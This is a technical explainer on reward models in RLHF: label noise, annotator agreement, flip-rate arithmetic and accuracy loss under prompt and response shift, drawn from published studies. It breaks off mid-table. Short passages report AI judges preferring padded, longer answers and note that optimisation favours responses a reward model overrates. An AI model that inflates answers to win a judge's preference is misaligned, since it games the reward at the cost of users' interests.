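# Preference data quantity, label noise and reward model accuracy under distribution shift

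## What are reward models trained on, and how noisy are the labels?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is meant to be higher for responses that people would prefer. Developers of AI assistants use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a language model, called the policy, writes responses and an algorithm adjusts it to produce responses with higher scores. Human annotators cannot read everything the policy writes during training, so they compare a sample of responses and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Its scores then replace their judgement on the rest.

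A reward model that replaces human annotators is only as good as its scores on responses that no annotator has compared. During training, the policy is given new prompts and its responses change. The labels are also noisy, because two people comparing the same pair of responses often choose differently, and some choices are mistakes. The usual answer to both problems is to collect more comparisons. But extra comparisons with noisy labels could improve a reward model slowly, leave it no better, or make it worse, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one of these outcomes for evidence of another.

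### One comparison and the training loss

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes how the company collected about 1.4 million comparisons. For each one, an annotator wrote a prompt and chose the better of two responses from different variants of the model. The prompt, the two responses and a label recording the choice make up a preference pair. The annotator also marked how strong the preference was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or "unsure". Annotators followed separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety.

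To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the probability of preferring response A to response B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training minimises the logistic loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), summed over all pairs. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't change it.

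*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an incorrect label from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dialogue dataset. A user asks how to study efficiently for a test. One response is a paragraph of sensible strategies and the other reads "That's a tough one." The annotator chose the second. Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the first response 1.2 and the second 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so its predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first is 69%. The loss would be −log 0.69 = 0.37 if the annotator had chosen the first response, but with the label in the dataset it is −log 0.31 = 1.17.

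Training pushes the score difference by one minus the probability that the model assigned to the recorded label, which is 0.31 for the right label and 0.69 for the wrong one. A wrong label therefore moves this model, which already ranks the pair correctly, more than twice as far as a right label does. If 100 annotators labelled this pair and 31 chose the worse response, the pushes would cancel and the scores would not change. The loss thus trains the model to predict how often annotators choose each response, including mistaken choices.

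### Prompt shift and response shift

Prompt shift is a change in the distribution of prompts between training and use. It occurs, for example, when a developer trains a reward model on questions about cooking and study habits, then uses it to score answers about tax law.

Response shift is a change in the responses that a reward model has to score, and it can occur even when the prompts stay the same. Each improved version of Llama 2-Chat wrote differently from the one before, and *Llama 2* warns that reward model accuracy can degrade quickly when the reward model has not seen the new kind of response. Meta therefore collected comparisons in weekly batches, with responses from the latest version of the policy. Best-of-N sampling has a similar effect. A developer samples N responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, which selects both for good responses and for responses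 that it overrates.

A shift in the responses being compared can also change how noisy the labels are. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers on the project independently labeled the same pairs of summaries. They agreed on about 80% of the easiest comparisons, which were between a summary from an early model and one written by a person. They agreed on about 65% of the hardest, which were between two summaries from the same policy trained by reinforcement learning.

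### How success is measured

Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that the annotator chose. Random guessing would score 50%. Studies report this measure most often, but it depends heavily on the test pairs. Meta's helpfulness model matched 63.2% of the labels on Meta's own helpfulness test set. Its accuracy was 80.7% on pairs where annotators had marked one response as significantly better and 54.7% on pairs where they had marked the difference as negligible.

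A reward model is calibrated if, among pairs for which it predicts a 70% preference, annotators choose the predicted response 70% of the time. Label errors affect calibration before they affect the ranking. Let the flip rate ε be the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of the correct one. If the better response should win with probability p, the recorded label favours it with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)p. At ε = 0.2, a pair with p = 0.99 yields a favourable label only 79% of the time. A model that fits those labels well will be underconfident about the true preference but will still order the two responses correctly. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports this pattern in trained models, whose predicted probabilities clustered more closely around 0.5 as the researchers flipped more labels.

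The third measure is gold reward after optimisation. An experimenter picks a stand-in for true preferences, called the gold reward. They train a policy on noisy labels, or on a reward model fitted to them, and score it with the gold reward. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used an 11-billion-parameter model as the gold reward and reported a win rate, the share of test prompts on which the trained policy's response beat the starting policy's. They had fitted the gold model to human comparisons, so it could reproduce any bias in those comparisons, and the win rate would not reveal it.

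A reward model's accuracy on test pairs may not predict the gold reward of a policy trained against it. *Llama 2* argues that, everything else being equal, a more accurate reward model translates directly into a better chat model. This is reasonable when the test pairs resemble what the policy writes. However, accuracy gives every test pair the same weight, while optimisation pushes the policy towards the responses with the highest scores. An error that affects few test pairs may affect most of these high-scoring responses.

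### Which labels are errors

Some labels are wrong because the annotator misread a response, lost concentration or pressed the wrong button. Experimenters usually simulate these mistakes by flipping each label with a fixed probability that doesn't depend on the two responses.

Many more doubtful labels come from near-ties. In another pair that Wang and colleagues print, a user asks for help with a running routine. One response is "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the other is "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" Annotators shouldn't be expected to agree on which is better. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators who make more mistakes when two responses are closer in quality. It sets the probability of a correct label to σ(βΔr), where Δr is the size of the true reward difference and β is the annotator's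 skill. With β = 1, labels are correct 95% of the time when the difference is 3 and 52.5% of the time when it is 0.1. With β = 0, they are correct 50% of the time, whatever the difference.

Errors from slips and near-ties are random in the sense that, given the true reward difference, nothing else about the responses predicts them. Systematic noise favours some feature that is not part of the intended preference, such as length. *ABC-Align* (2026) separates the two in a simulation where the true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features. Random noise is drawn afresh for each comparison, while a biased labeler applies the same slightly wrong weights every time and so repeats the same mistake when asked again.

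Some AI labelers have preferred longer answers even when the extra text added no information. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) took 23 answers that contained lists and padded each one with a reworded copy of its own list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. The same judges also tended to favour whichever answer came first. If the order of the responses is random, the errors this causes are unrelated to any feature of the text, so they affect a dataset like random mistakes, unlike errors caused by a preference for length.

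Users can also disagree without either one mislabeling the pair, as when one wants a short answer and another wants a thorough one. According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), standard training can accommodate this disagreement if we assume that the preference probability is the share of a population that prefers A, and that each label is a random draw from that population. A minority label is then a correct report from a member of the minority.

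*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had labelled each pair. In MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs built largely on real user requests, annotators' preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

Labels that result from slips or reward padding are errors because they go against the annotator's own instructions. A label that favors the slightly worse of two near-equal responses is technically an error, but a useful one, because a nearly even split trains the reward model to score the responses similarly. A minority preference is an error only once someone has decided whose preferences the model should follow. Under the training loss, a 70–30 split has the same effect on the scores whether it comes from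 careless annotators, a hard choice or two groups of people with different tastes.

Better procedures can reduce some of the disagreement. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, reports that unanimous agreement about whether a response was correct rose from 61% to 75% after the instructions to annotators were improved. The OpenAI researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. That figure is hard to interpret because discussion can uncover mistakes but also make people conform.

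### Published estimates

The most direct evidence of label noise comes from having two people label the same pair. *DMoERM* (2024), a paper on reward model design, puts the usual consistency of human preference labels at 60–75%. OpenAI estimated agreement of 73%, ±3 points, for its summary comparisons. Wang and colleagues cite 72.6% among OpenAI's labelers for instruction-following and about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. Annotators also disagree in more recent collections. In *SocialArena* (2026), which tests social intelligence in language models, three annotators each chose one of four labels for every sample. All three agreed on 39.18% of samples and all chose different labels on 8.29%. These figures imply about 57% agreement between any two annotators, compared with 25% from guessing.

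Two papers have compiled noise figures across datasets, but the figures are less comparable than they look. Gao and colleagues state that 20–40% of the preference pairs used in training are noisy. The table supporting that claim lists three different quantities under one heading. Its human row, 19–37% on the MT-bench question set, is 100% minus the agreement rates that Zheng and colleagues measured, which were 81% without ties and 63% with them. With ties included, guessing gives 33% agreement, so the 37% is not a flip rate on a two-way choice. The labels came from 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom Zheng and colleagues considered more skilled than average crowd workers. Gao and colleagues wrongly attribute the labels to crowd workers.

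Other rows measure how often an AI labeler disagrees with human labels. Some of these come from a Google study of AI feedback and are apparently based on its "AI-labeler alignment", which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes as the degree of agreement between AI and human labelers. The remaining rows are reward model error rates. For Meta's data, the 36.8% is 100% minus the helpfulness model's 63.2% accuracy. Because the human labels also contain errors, none of these figures separates the AI labeler's or reward model's mistakes from the human labelers' mistakes.

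Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead estimated label noise with Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags an example when a fitted model assigns its label a low probability. This estimate is a model-based guess, made without a second person looking at the data. Their paper, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, also proposes a training method for noisy data.

| Data | Published figure | What it measures | Compiled by |
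|---|---|---|---|
| MT-bench | 19–37% | Disagreement between two human labelers | Gao and colleagues |
| MT-bench | 15–34% | Disagreement between GPT-4 and human labelers | Gao and colleagues |
| Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | 22% | Disagreement between an AI labeler and human labels | Gao and colleagues |
| Meta helpfulness and safety | 41.4–41.9% | Disagreement between GPT-4 and human labels | Gao and colleagues |
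| Meta helpfulness and safety | 35.5–36.8% | Reward model error against human labels | Gao and colleagues |
| Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | 21.3–27% | Reward model error against human labels | Gao and colleagues |
| Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) | 26.3% | Reward model error against human labels | Gao and colleagues |
| SHP | 47.77% | Share of labels flagged by Cleanlab | Pan and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF | 38.97% | Share of labels flagged by Cleanlab | Pan and colleagues |
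| UltraFeedback | 6.09% | Share of labels flagged by Cleanlab | Pan and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | 3.58% | Share of labels flagged by Cleanlab | Pan and colleagues |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.44% | Share of labels flagged by Cleanlab | Pan and colleagues |

The high Cleanlab figures cannot be flip rates for comparisons. If random errors had reversed 47.77% of the SHP labels, even a perfect reward model would match only about 52% of them, yet Meta's helpfulness model matched 80.0%. Pan and colleagues probably used labels on single responses. Their 321,600 samples from HH-RLHF are about twice the 161,000 training pairs that Gao and colleagues count, so each response was apparently entered separately as chosen or rejected. A good response that lost to a better one would then look like a labeling mistake. A low share of flags means that the labels are predictable, which can also result from a consistent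 bias. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, for example, and would be predictable if GPT-4 consistently preferred long answers.

Wang and colleagues used reward models to guess how many preference pairs are mislabeled. They trained ten models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the score differences. The average contradicted the recorded label for about 25% of the training pairs. On validation pairs, GPT-4's choices matched 16.4% of the original labels in the 500 pairs where the average contradicted the label most strongly, 54.4% where the average was close to zero, and 95.6% where it supported the label most strongly. The 25% therefore contains many probable errors and a good number of near-ties, though GPT-4's choices can also be wrong.

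### From agreement to a flip rate

Agreement between annotators is easy to measure, and under strong assumptions it yields a flip rate. Suppose that every pair has a correct label and that two annotators each get it wrong with probability ε, independently of one another. They disagree when exactly one of them errs, which happens with probability 2ε(1 − ε). Agreement is therefore

A = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε), which gives ε = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

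Agreement of 0.6 implies a flip rate ε of about 0.28, and agreement of 0.7 implies about 0.18. The flip rate is lower than the disagreement rate because a mistake by either annotator alone produces a disagreement.

Most datasets and test sets have only one label per comparison, so a perfect reward model would match the label only when the annotator was right, a fraction 1 − ε of the time. At the usual levels of annotator agreement, its measured accuracy would be about 72% to 82%. The reward models and AI judges in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) matched roughly 57% to 66% of human preference labels, which is much closer to a ceiling in the 70s than to 100%.

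Label noise also shrinks the measured differences between models. With a flip rate of ε, measured accuracy equals ε + (1 − 2ε) times true accuracy, so a model that scores 65% on labels with a flip rate of 0.2 ranks 75% of pairs correctly. A ten-point gain in true accuracy shows up as 6.4 points at ε = 0.18 and 4.4 points at ε = 0.28, which an experimenter with a small test set could easily miss.

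The weakest assumption is that every pair has the same flip rate. Suppose half the prompts are sums, on which annotators never err, and half ask for a poem, on which their labels are coin tosses. Two annotators agree on all of the first half and on 50% of the second, which makes 75% overall. The formula turns 75% into a flip rate of 0.15, but the real average is 0.25. In general, when the flip rate varies from pair to pair around a mean of ε̄,

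A = 1 − 2ε̄(1 − ε̄) + 2 Var(ε)

Variance in the flip rate across pairs raises agreement, so a conversion that ignores it understates the average flip rate and overstates the ceiling. However, if no pair has a flip rate above one half, the average cannot exceed the disagreement rate, 1 − A. It equals that rate only when every pair has a flip rate of either zero or one half.

| Agreement between two annotators | Flip rate if equal on all pairs | Largest average flip rate if it varies | Ceiling on measured accuracy |
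|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 40% | 60–72% |
| 63% | 25% | 37% | 63–75% |
| 70% | 18% | 30% | 70–82% |
| 73% | 16% | 27% | 73–84% |
| 81% | 11% | 19% | 81–89% |

OpenAI's summary data give a rough idea of where the true values lie in these ranges. A single labeler agreed with the researchers on 72% of comparisons, and the majority of three labelers agreed with them on 77%. If labelers were certain about some pairs and guessed at random on the rest, taking a majority would not raise agreement, because the majority of three random guesses is still random. If labels were instead flipped at the same rate on every pair, the 73% agreement among labelers would predict a rise to about 78%. The measured rise is close to that, which puts this dataset nearer the equal-rate end. This is only one dataset, and the 72% and 77% come from the subset of it with enough shared labels.

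When annotators share errors, the conversion underestimates the flip rate, and no such range accounts for this. Two annotators who both favour longer answers will agree even when both are wrong. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers both by choosing between two and by scoring each alone, and the two methods agreed on 97% of the pairs where neither gave a tie. The formula converts that into a flip rate of 1.5%. But GPT-4 matched the human labelers on only 85% of pairs. If the humans erred independently at the 11% rate implied by their 81% agreement with each other, GPT-4's error rate is between 5% and 6%.

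When people really differ in their preferences, the formula's result can't be read as an error rate. If a population split 82 to 18 on every question, two people would agree about 70% of the time without either making a mistake. The ceiling on accuracy would be the same, since a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match 82% of single labels, but it would be wrong to call the other 18% errors.

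Noise that varies by prompt also complicates any test of generalisation, because measured accuracy can fall on unfamiliar prompts even when the reward model is no worse on them. If annotators reverse 10% of labels on familiar prompts and 30% on unfamiliar ones, a perfect reward model will score 90% on the first and 70% on the second.

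## How much accuracy do reward models lose on new prompts and new responses?

The simplest way to measure the effect of a shift is to change the text that a finished reward model scores. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, using a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. The model was a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model with under half a billion parameters, and its training data included OpenAI's summary comparisons. They tested it on comparisons from that dataset, where the prompt is a text and the responses are two summaries of it. They then machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish, and kept the original labels.

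| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2 points, and translating the summaries lowered it by 6.6. Label noise makes these losses look smaller than they are. If each label has a 16% chance of being flipped, which is consistent with how often these labelers agreed, a measured loss of 6.6 points corresponds to a true loss of nearly 10. However, a bad translation can also turn the better summary into the worse one. The original label is then wrong, and a reward model that disagrees with it has not made an error.

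LeVine and colleagues computed the calibration error by sorting predictions into ten groups by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If the model was overconfident in every group, its average confidence was about 87% on English text, about 81% with translated prompts, and still about 86% with translated summaries, even though accuracy on those had fallen to 66%.

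The researchers also varied the size of the shift by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing words. Light damage to the summaries lowered accuracy faster than confidence, so calibration got worse. Under heavy damage, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on intact text. This improvement is only weakly reassuring, because there may be no better summary when both are random words, and a model that gives each about a 50% chance of being better is then well calibrated. Translation had about the same effect as damaging 15% of the words, which is in the range where the model was overconfident.

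Accuracy fell less than the researchers expected even when the prompts were random, so the reward model must have based many of its choices on the summaries alone. This may be partly because both summaries share a prompt, so any effect the prompt has equally on both scores cancels out in the difference between them. Changing the summaries, however, affects the features that separate them. A reward model that barely uses the prompt would also lose little accuracy on unfamiliar prompts, but it could give a high score to a fluent summary of the wrong text. A small loss on unfamiliar prompts is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

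LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect shifted inputs from the two scores alone. Given one familiar pair and one shifted pair, their method rated the shifted pair as more unusual 73% of the time when the summaries were in another language and 63% of the time when the prompts were. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

### Unseen prompts and unseen response models

Reward models more often have to score responses from a new language model, which is a milder shift than translation. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested all four combinations of seen and unseen prompts with seen and unseen response models. They used UltraFeedback, where each prompt has four responses from a pool of 17 models. They relabelled the pairs with the preferences of ArmoRM, an existing reward model that served as the gold reward.

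The researchers trained the reward models on 51,200 prompts with two responses each and used the other two responses to those prompts as the in-domain test. They held out part of UltraFeedback to provide unseen prompts. To get unseen responses, they had four other models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters answer both the training prompts and the held-out prompts.

The paper reports accuracy for the in-domain test and Kendall's τ for the other three. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly, so without ties accuracy equals (1 + τ) / 2. Converting τ to accuracy lets us compare the results for ordinary Bradley-Terry training across all four tests.

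| Reward model | Seen prompts, seen response models | Unseen prompts, seen response models | Seen prompts, unseen response models | Both unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 81.3% | 80.8% | 75.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 84.2% | 84.2% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 84.8% | 84.0% | 81.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 85.0% | 85.3% | 79.6% | 79.4% |

The reward model loses less than one point of accuracy on unseen prompts and about 4 to 6 points on responses from unseen models. The small loss on unseen prompts is only weak evidence about prompt shift, because those prompts are a random sample from the same dataset as the training prompts.

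The accuracy loss on responses from unseen models may come partly from unfamiliarity and partly from the responses being harder to rank. The original pool ranges from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4, while the four new models are all fairly small, so their responses may be closer in quality. Training another reward model on the new responses would show how much of the loss comes from unfamiliarity, but the experiment did not include this comparison.

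Hong and colleagues attribute poor generalisation to the way ordinary training increases score differences. A reward model represents each prompt and response as a vector, called a hidden state, and multiplies it by a vector of weights to get the score. The length of the weight vector hardly changed during training. The differences between hidden states grew instead, and the lengths of the hidden states became more variable, including on unseen data. The proposed remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty to the loss for each batch of training pairs:

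penalty = λ × (average of all scores in the batch)²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The Bradley-Terry loss does not constrain the average score, so the penalty keeps it near zero. The paper also argues that the penalty restrains individual extreme scores. But as defined, it pushes every score in the batch by the same amount, so any effect on outliers must be indirect.

On unseen prompts with responses from unseen models, the regularisation penalty raised accuracy by up to 1.2 points, though the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gained almost nothing. The difference was clearer when Hong and colleagues trained a policy against each version of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen reward model. The gold reward kept rising with the regularised version but stopped improving in the second half of training with the ordinary one.

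### Explicit and implicit reward models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on comparisons, raising the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. The resulting policy can still score a response y to a prompt x, using the implicit reward

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where π is the probability under the trained policy, π_ref is the probability under a reference model, usually the policy before DPO, and β is a constant.

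Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared these implicit rewards with ordinary, explicit reward models in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback or conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots. They tested each model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets.

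The explicit reward models scored between 70.8% and 82.5% on their own datasets and averaged between 62.2% and 69.2% on other datasets. Accuracy fell by 3.4 to 14.2 points, depending on the model. The implicit models did about as well on their own datasets, but the explicit models were more accurate in over 90% of the out-of-distribution comparisons, by about 3 points on average.

With Gemma-7B trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit model scored 75.3% on held-out pairs and the explicit model 71.7%, but on the other datasets the implicit model scored 66.3% and the explicit model 68.3%. Choosing between them by held-out accuracy would therefore have selected the model that generalised worse. Lin and colleagues suggest that an implicit reward depends on how well the model generates text, and that generating text may be harder to learn than telling two responses apart. The explicit model also did better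 in their separate tests of prompt shift, from Reddit posts to news articles, and response shift, with new responses from Llama 3 models.

The size of a loss also depends on the baseline. These are the accuracies of the explicit Gemma-2B models on the three training datasets:

| Training data | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 58.0% | 74.4% |
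| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| Arena | 66.2% | 54.2% | 74.1% |

The model trained on UltraFeedback scored 20 points lower on HH-RLHF than on its own test set. Training on a different dataset accounts for about 12 of those points, since even the model trained on HH-RLHF reached only 70.4% there, probably because HH-RLHF's labels are noisy. On Arena, the UltraFeedback model scored 3 points lower than on its own test set but matched the model trained on Arena. A model's drop in accuracy from its own test set to another therefore reflects both the distribution shift and differences in how hard or noisy the test sets are.

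### Training on a weaker model's labels

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, separated the accuracy lost to imperfect labels from the accuracy lost on a new dataset. They studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels data for a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. A weak teacher with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters learned from the original labels on half of a dataset, then labelled the other half with probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the first response was better. The researchers trained a student with 8 billion parameters on these labels and compared it with a model of the same size trained on the original ones. They used three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, and tested each student on the two in its category that it had not been trained on.

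With plain training, the students fell short of the models trained on original labels by an average of 1.0 point on their own datasets and 6.4 points on unseen ones. Le and colleagues attribute 1.15 of those 6.4 points to the weak labels. The other 5.2 points remained with the original labels, so perfect relabelling would have closed less than a fifth of the gap. This split can't be read as a general ratio between noise and shift, because the teacher's errors probably follow its own biases and so are closer to systematic noise than to random flips, and because the original labels also contain errors.

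The plain students were usually more accurate than their teachers on unseen datasets, although the paper concludes that in-distribution gains can fail to transfer. They led in 22 of 24 tests, and their average lead was 2.4 points, compared with 1.2 on their own datasets. They compared less favorably with models trained on the original labels.

The researchers also tested a penalty that keeps the student's hidden states close to those of the model before fine-tuning. It reduced the gap on unseen datasets from 6.4 to 5.5 points, about as modest a gain as Hong and colleagues obtained. The datasets differ in prompts, responses and annotators all at once, so the results don't show which of these caused the loss.

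### Do public benchmarks test generalisation?

Many published accuracy figures come from benchmarks. *RewardBench* (2024) describes its test queries as out-of-distribution, but whether they are depends on each reward model's training data, which benchmarks do not control, as Lin and colleagues point out. RewardBench takes many of its pairs from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two widely used public test sets, so a developer's training data could easily include similar prompts.

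RewardBench is more informative when the training data are known. Lin and colleagues' explicit Gemma-2B reward models averaged 69.4% accuracy on RewardBench after training on UltraFeedback, 68.5% after HH-RLHF and 56.3% after Arena. All three scored below the 50% expected from guessing on the benchmark's hard chat questions.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses new prompts collected from people instead of reusing prompts from other evaluations. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Much of that drop could come from the format. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), in five of RewardBench 2's six subsets, the model must pick one good response out of four. A reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would rank the good response above all three bad ones only 73% of the time, if the three results were independent. New prompts reduce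 the risk that a model has trained on the test questions, but they can still resemble its training data, as Hong and colleagues' held-out prompts did.

RM-Bench tests whether reward models can detect subtle differences between responses. In Hong and colleagues' tests, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored 88.4% on the benchmark's easy pairs and 47.8% on its hard pairs. A comparable model trained with the strongest sum-to-zero penalty scored 81.9% on the easy pairs and 55.7% on the hard ones. Both models scored 70% overall. A low score on the hard pairs could mean that the text is unfamiliar or that the two responses are difficult to tell apart.

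*RMGAP* (2026) tests more directly whether reward models use the prompt. Its benchmark uses four responses in different styles, each with a prompt written to suit it. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. If the benchmark compares each response with the others under all four prompts, a reward model that ignored the prompt and always gave a response the same score would be right on half of the pairs. Three Skywork models with 8 billion parameters scored between 65% and 70%, which is consistent with the weakness that LeVine and colleagues found.

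Benchmark scores may also fail to predict how useful a reward model is in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, among the strongest models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. However, Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with downstream performance.

### Dataset size and label noise in these studies

None of these experiments varies the number of comparisons while keeping everything else the same. LeVine and colleagues tested one finished model, and Hong and colleagues used the same 51,200 training pairs for every reward model in their test of seen and unseen prompts and responses. Lin and colleagues' training sets differ in size, with 22,000 comparisons listed for Arena, 115,000 for HH-RLHF and 340,000 for UltraFeedback. For all three language models, average out-of-distribution accuracy rose with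 the size of the training set. But GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback while people labelled the other two, the prompts and responses came from different sources, and each model was tested on a slightly different set of five tests.

Only Le and colleagues compare better labels with worse ones, and they do not vary the error rate step by step. These studies therefore measure the size of the accuracy loss but not how more data affects it.

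## When should more noisy comparisons help on new prompts?

More comparisons should help when labelling mistakes are random, because random mistakes average out. Even if only a small majority of labels favour the better response, a reward model trained on enough of them should learn the right order. The number required depends on the flip rate and on how much the new comparisons resemble the old ones.

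### What random flips do to the scores

Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators prefer response A to response B with probability σ(Δ), where Δ is the true reward difference. With random flips at rate ε, the recorded label favours A with probability

P = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε(1 − σ(Δ)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)

As long as ε is below one half, the better response still wins most of the labels, but by a smaller majority.

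Ordinary training fits a score difference of ln(P / (1 − P)), the value that would produce this majority. At ε = 0.25, P cannot exceed 0.75, so the reward model learns a difference of at most ln 3, about 1.1, even when every careful annotator would choose A.

| True reward difference | Preference without flips | Preference with 25% flips | Learned difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 56% | 0.25 |
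| 1 | 73% | 62% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 88% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 98% | 74% | 1.05 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 75% | 1.10 |

More data does not undo this shrinkage, because the reward model is fitting the labels correctly. A developer who knows the flip rate can correct the loss for it.

### How many more comparisons noise requires

If the better response in a pair should win 55% of the time, its expected win rate is 5 points above an even split. With n labels, the standard error of the measured win rate is about 50/√n points, so 400 labels are needed to make the 5-point margin twice the standard error. A flip rate of 0.25 reduces the margin to 2.5 points but leaves the standard error about the same, which raises the number of labels needed to 1,600.

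Flipping each label with probability ε multiplies the majority's expected margin by 1 − 2ε. Random error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so making up for the smaller margin takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. This factor is exact only for near-ties. When the preference is clear, clean labels are almost unanimous and flips add most of the randomness, so estimating the size of the reward difference as precisely as before takes even more labels.

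| Flip rate | Extra labels, near-tie | Extra labels, 90% preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.25 | 4 times | 9.3 times |
| 0.4 | 25 times | 68 times |

The larger factors matter less for ranking, because a reward model needs few labels to get the order of a clear pair right.

Agreement between annotators gives a rough upper limit on the near-tie factor. If all pairs have the same flip rate and annotators err independently, the factor is at most 1/(2A − 1), where A is the agreement rate. That limit is 2.2 for OpenAI's summary labelers, who agreed with each other 73% of the time, and 3.8 for Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers, who agreed 63% of the time. The true factors are probably lower, because some disagreements are over near-ties and aren't slips.

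Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a version of this result for policies trained directly on comparisons with a corrected loss. Their limit on the error is proportional to

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters, so the number of comparisons needed again grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)². They assume that the developer knows the flip rate and that the training responses cover the relevant features, and they explain how to apply the same correction to reward models. In their experiment on film reviews, they flipped 40% of the labels in a single set of 10,000 training pairs. They did not vary the size of the set, so the experiment doesn't test whether 25 times as many comparisons would make up for the flips.

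Under this theory, noisy labels increase the number of comparisons needed to reach a given accuracy, but they don't change the rate at which random error falls as comparisons are added. Doubling the number of comparisons cuts this error by 29%, whether the labels are clean or noisy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) likewise finds that noisy labels do not change the long-run limit on a policy's performance.

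### Which new comparisons the training data cover

So far, the new comparisons have been of the same kind as the old ones. To analyze new prompts, we treat the hidden state φ as a fixed list of features. The score is then a weighted sum, r = θ · φ, and training learns only the weights θ. For given weights, the predicted preference depends only on v, the difference between the two responses' features.

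Let Σ be the covariance matrix of these differences in the training data. It records how much the paired responses differ on each feature, and which features tend to differ together. For near-ties, the standard error of the predicted reward difference, which is the typical size of its random error, is about

(2 / (1 − 2ε)) × √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v / n)

This assumes a correction for the shrinkage, though leaving it out reduces both the predicted difference and its error. The term vᵀΣ⁻¹v is larger when the new responses differ in ways that were rarer in training.

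For example, suppose a developer collects 10,000 comparisons of answers to questions about cooking and study habits. In every pair, one answer is more complete than the other. In one pair in 100, only one answer cites a source, and citing a source is unrelated to completeness. The developer then uses the reward model on questions about tax law, where answers often differ in whether they cite a source. Suppose completeness and citing a source each add 0.2 to the true reward, so an answer that is better in only one of these ways would be preferred 55% of the time.

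| New pair differs only in | vᵀΣ⁻¹v | Standard error, no flips | Wrong order, no flips | Standard error, 25% flips | Wrong order, 25% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 1 | 0.02 | Under 0.001% | 0.04 | Under 0.001% |
| Sources | 100 | 0.2 | 16% | 0.4 | 31% |

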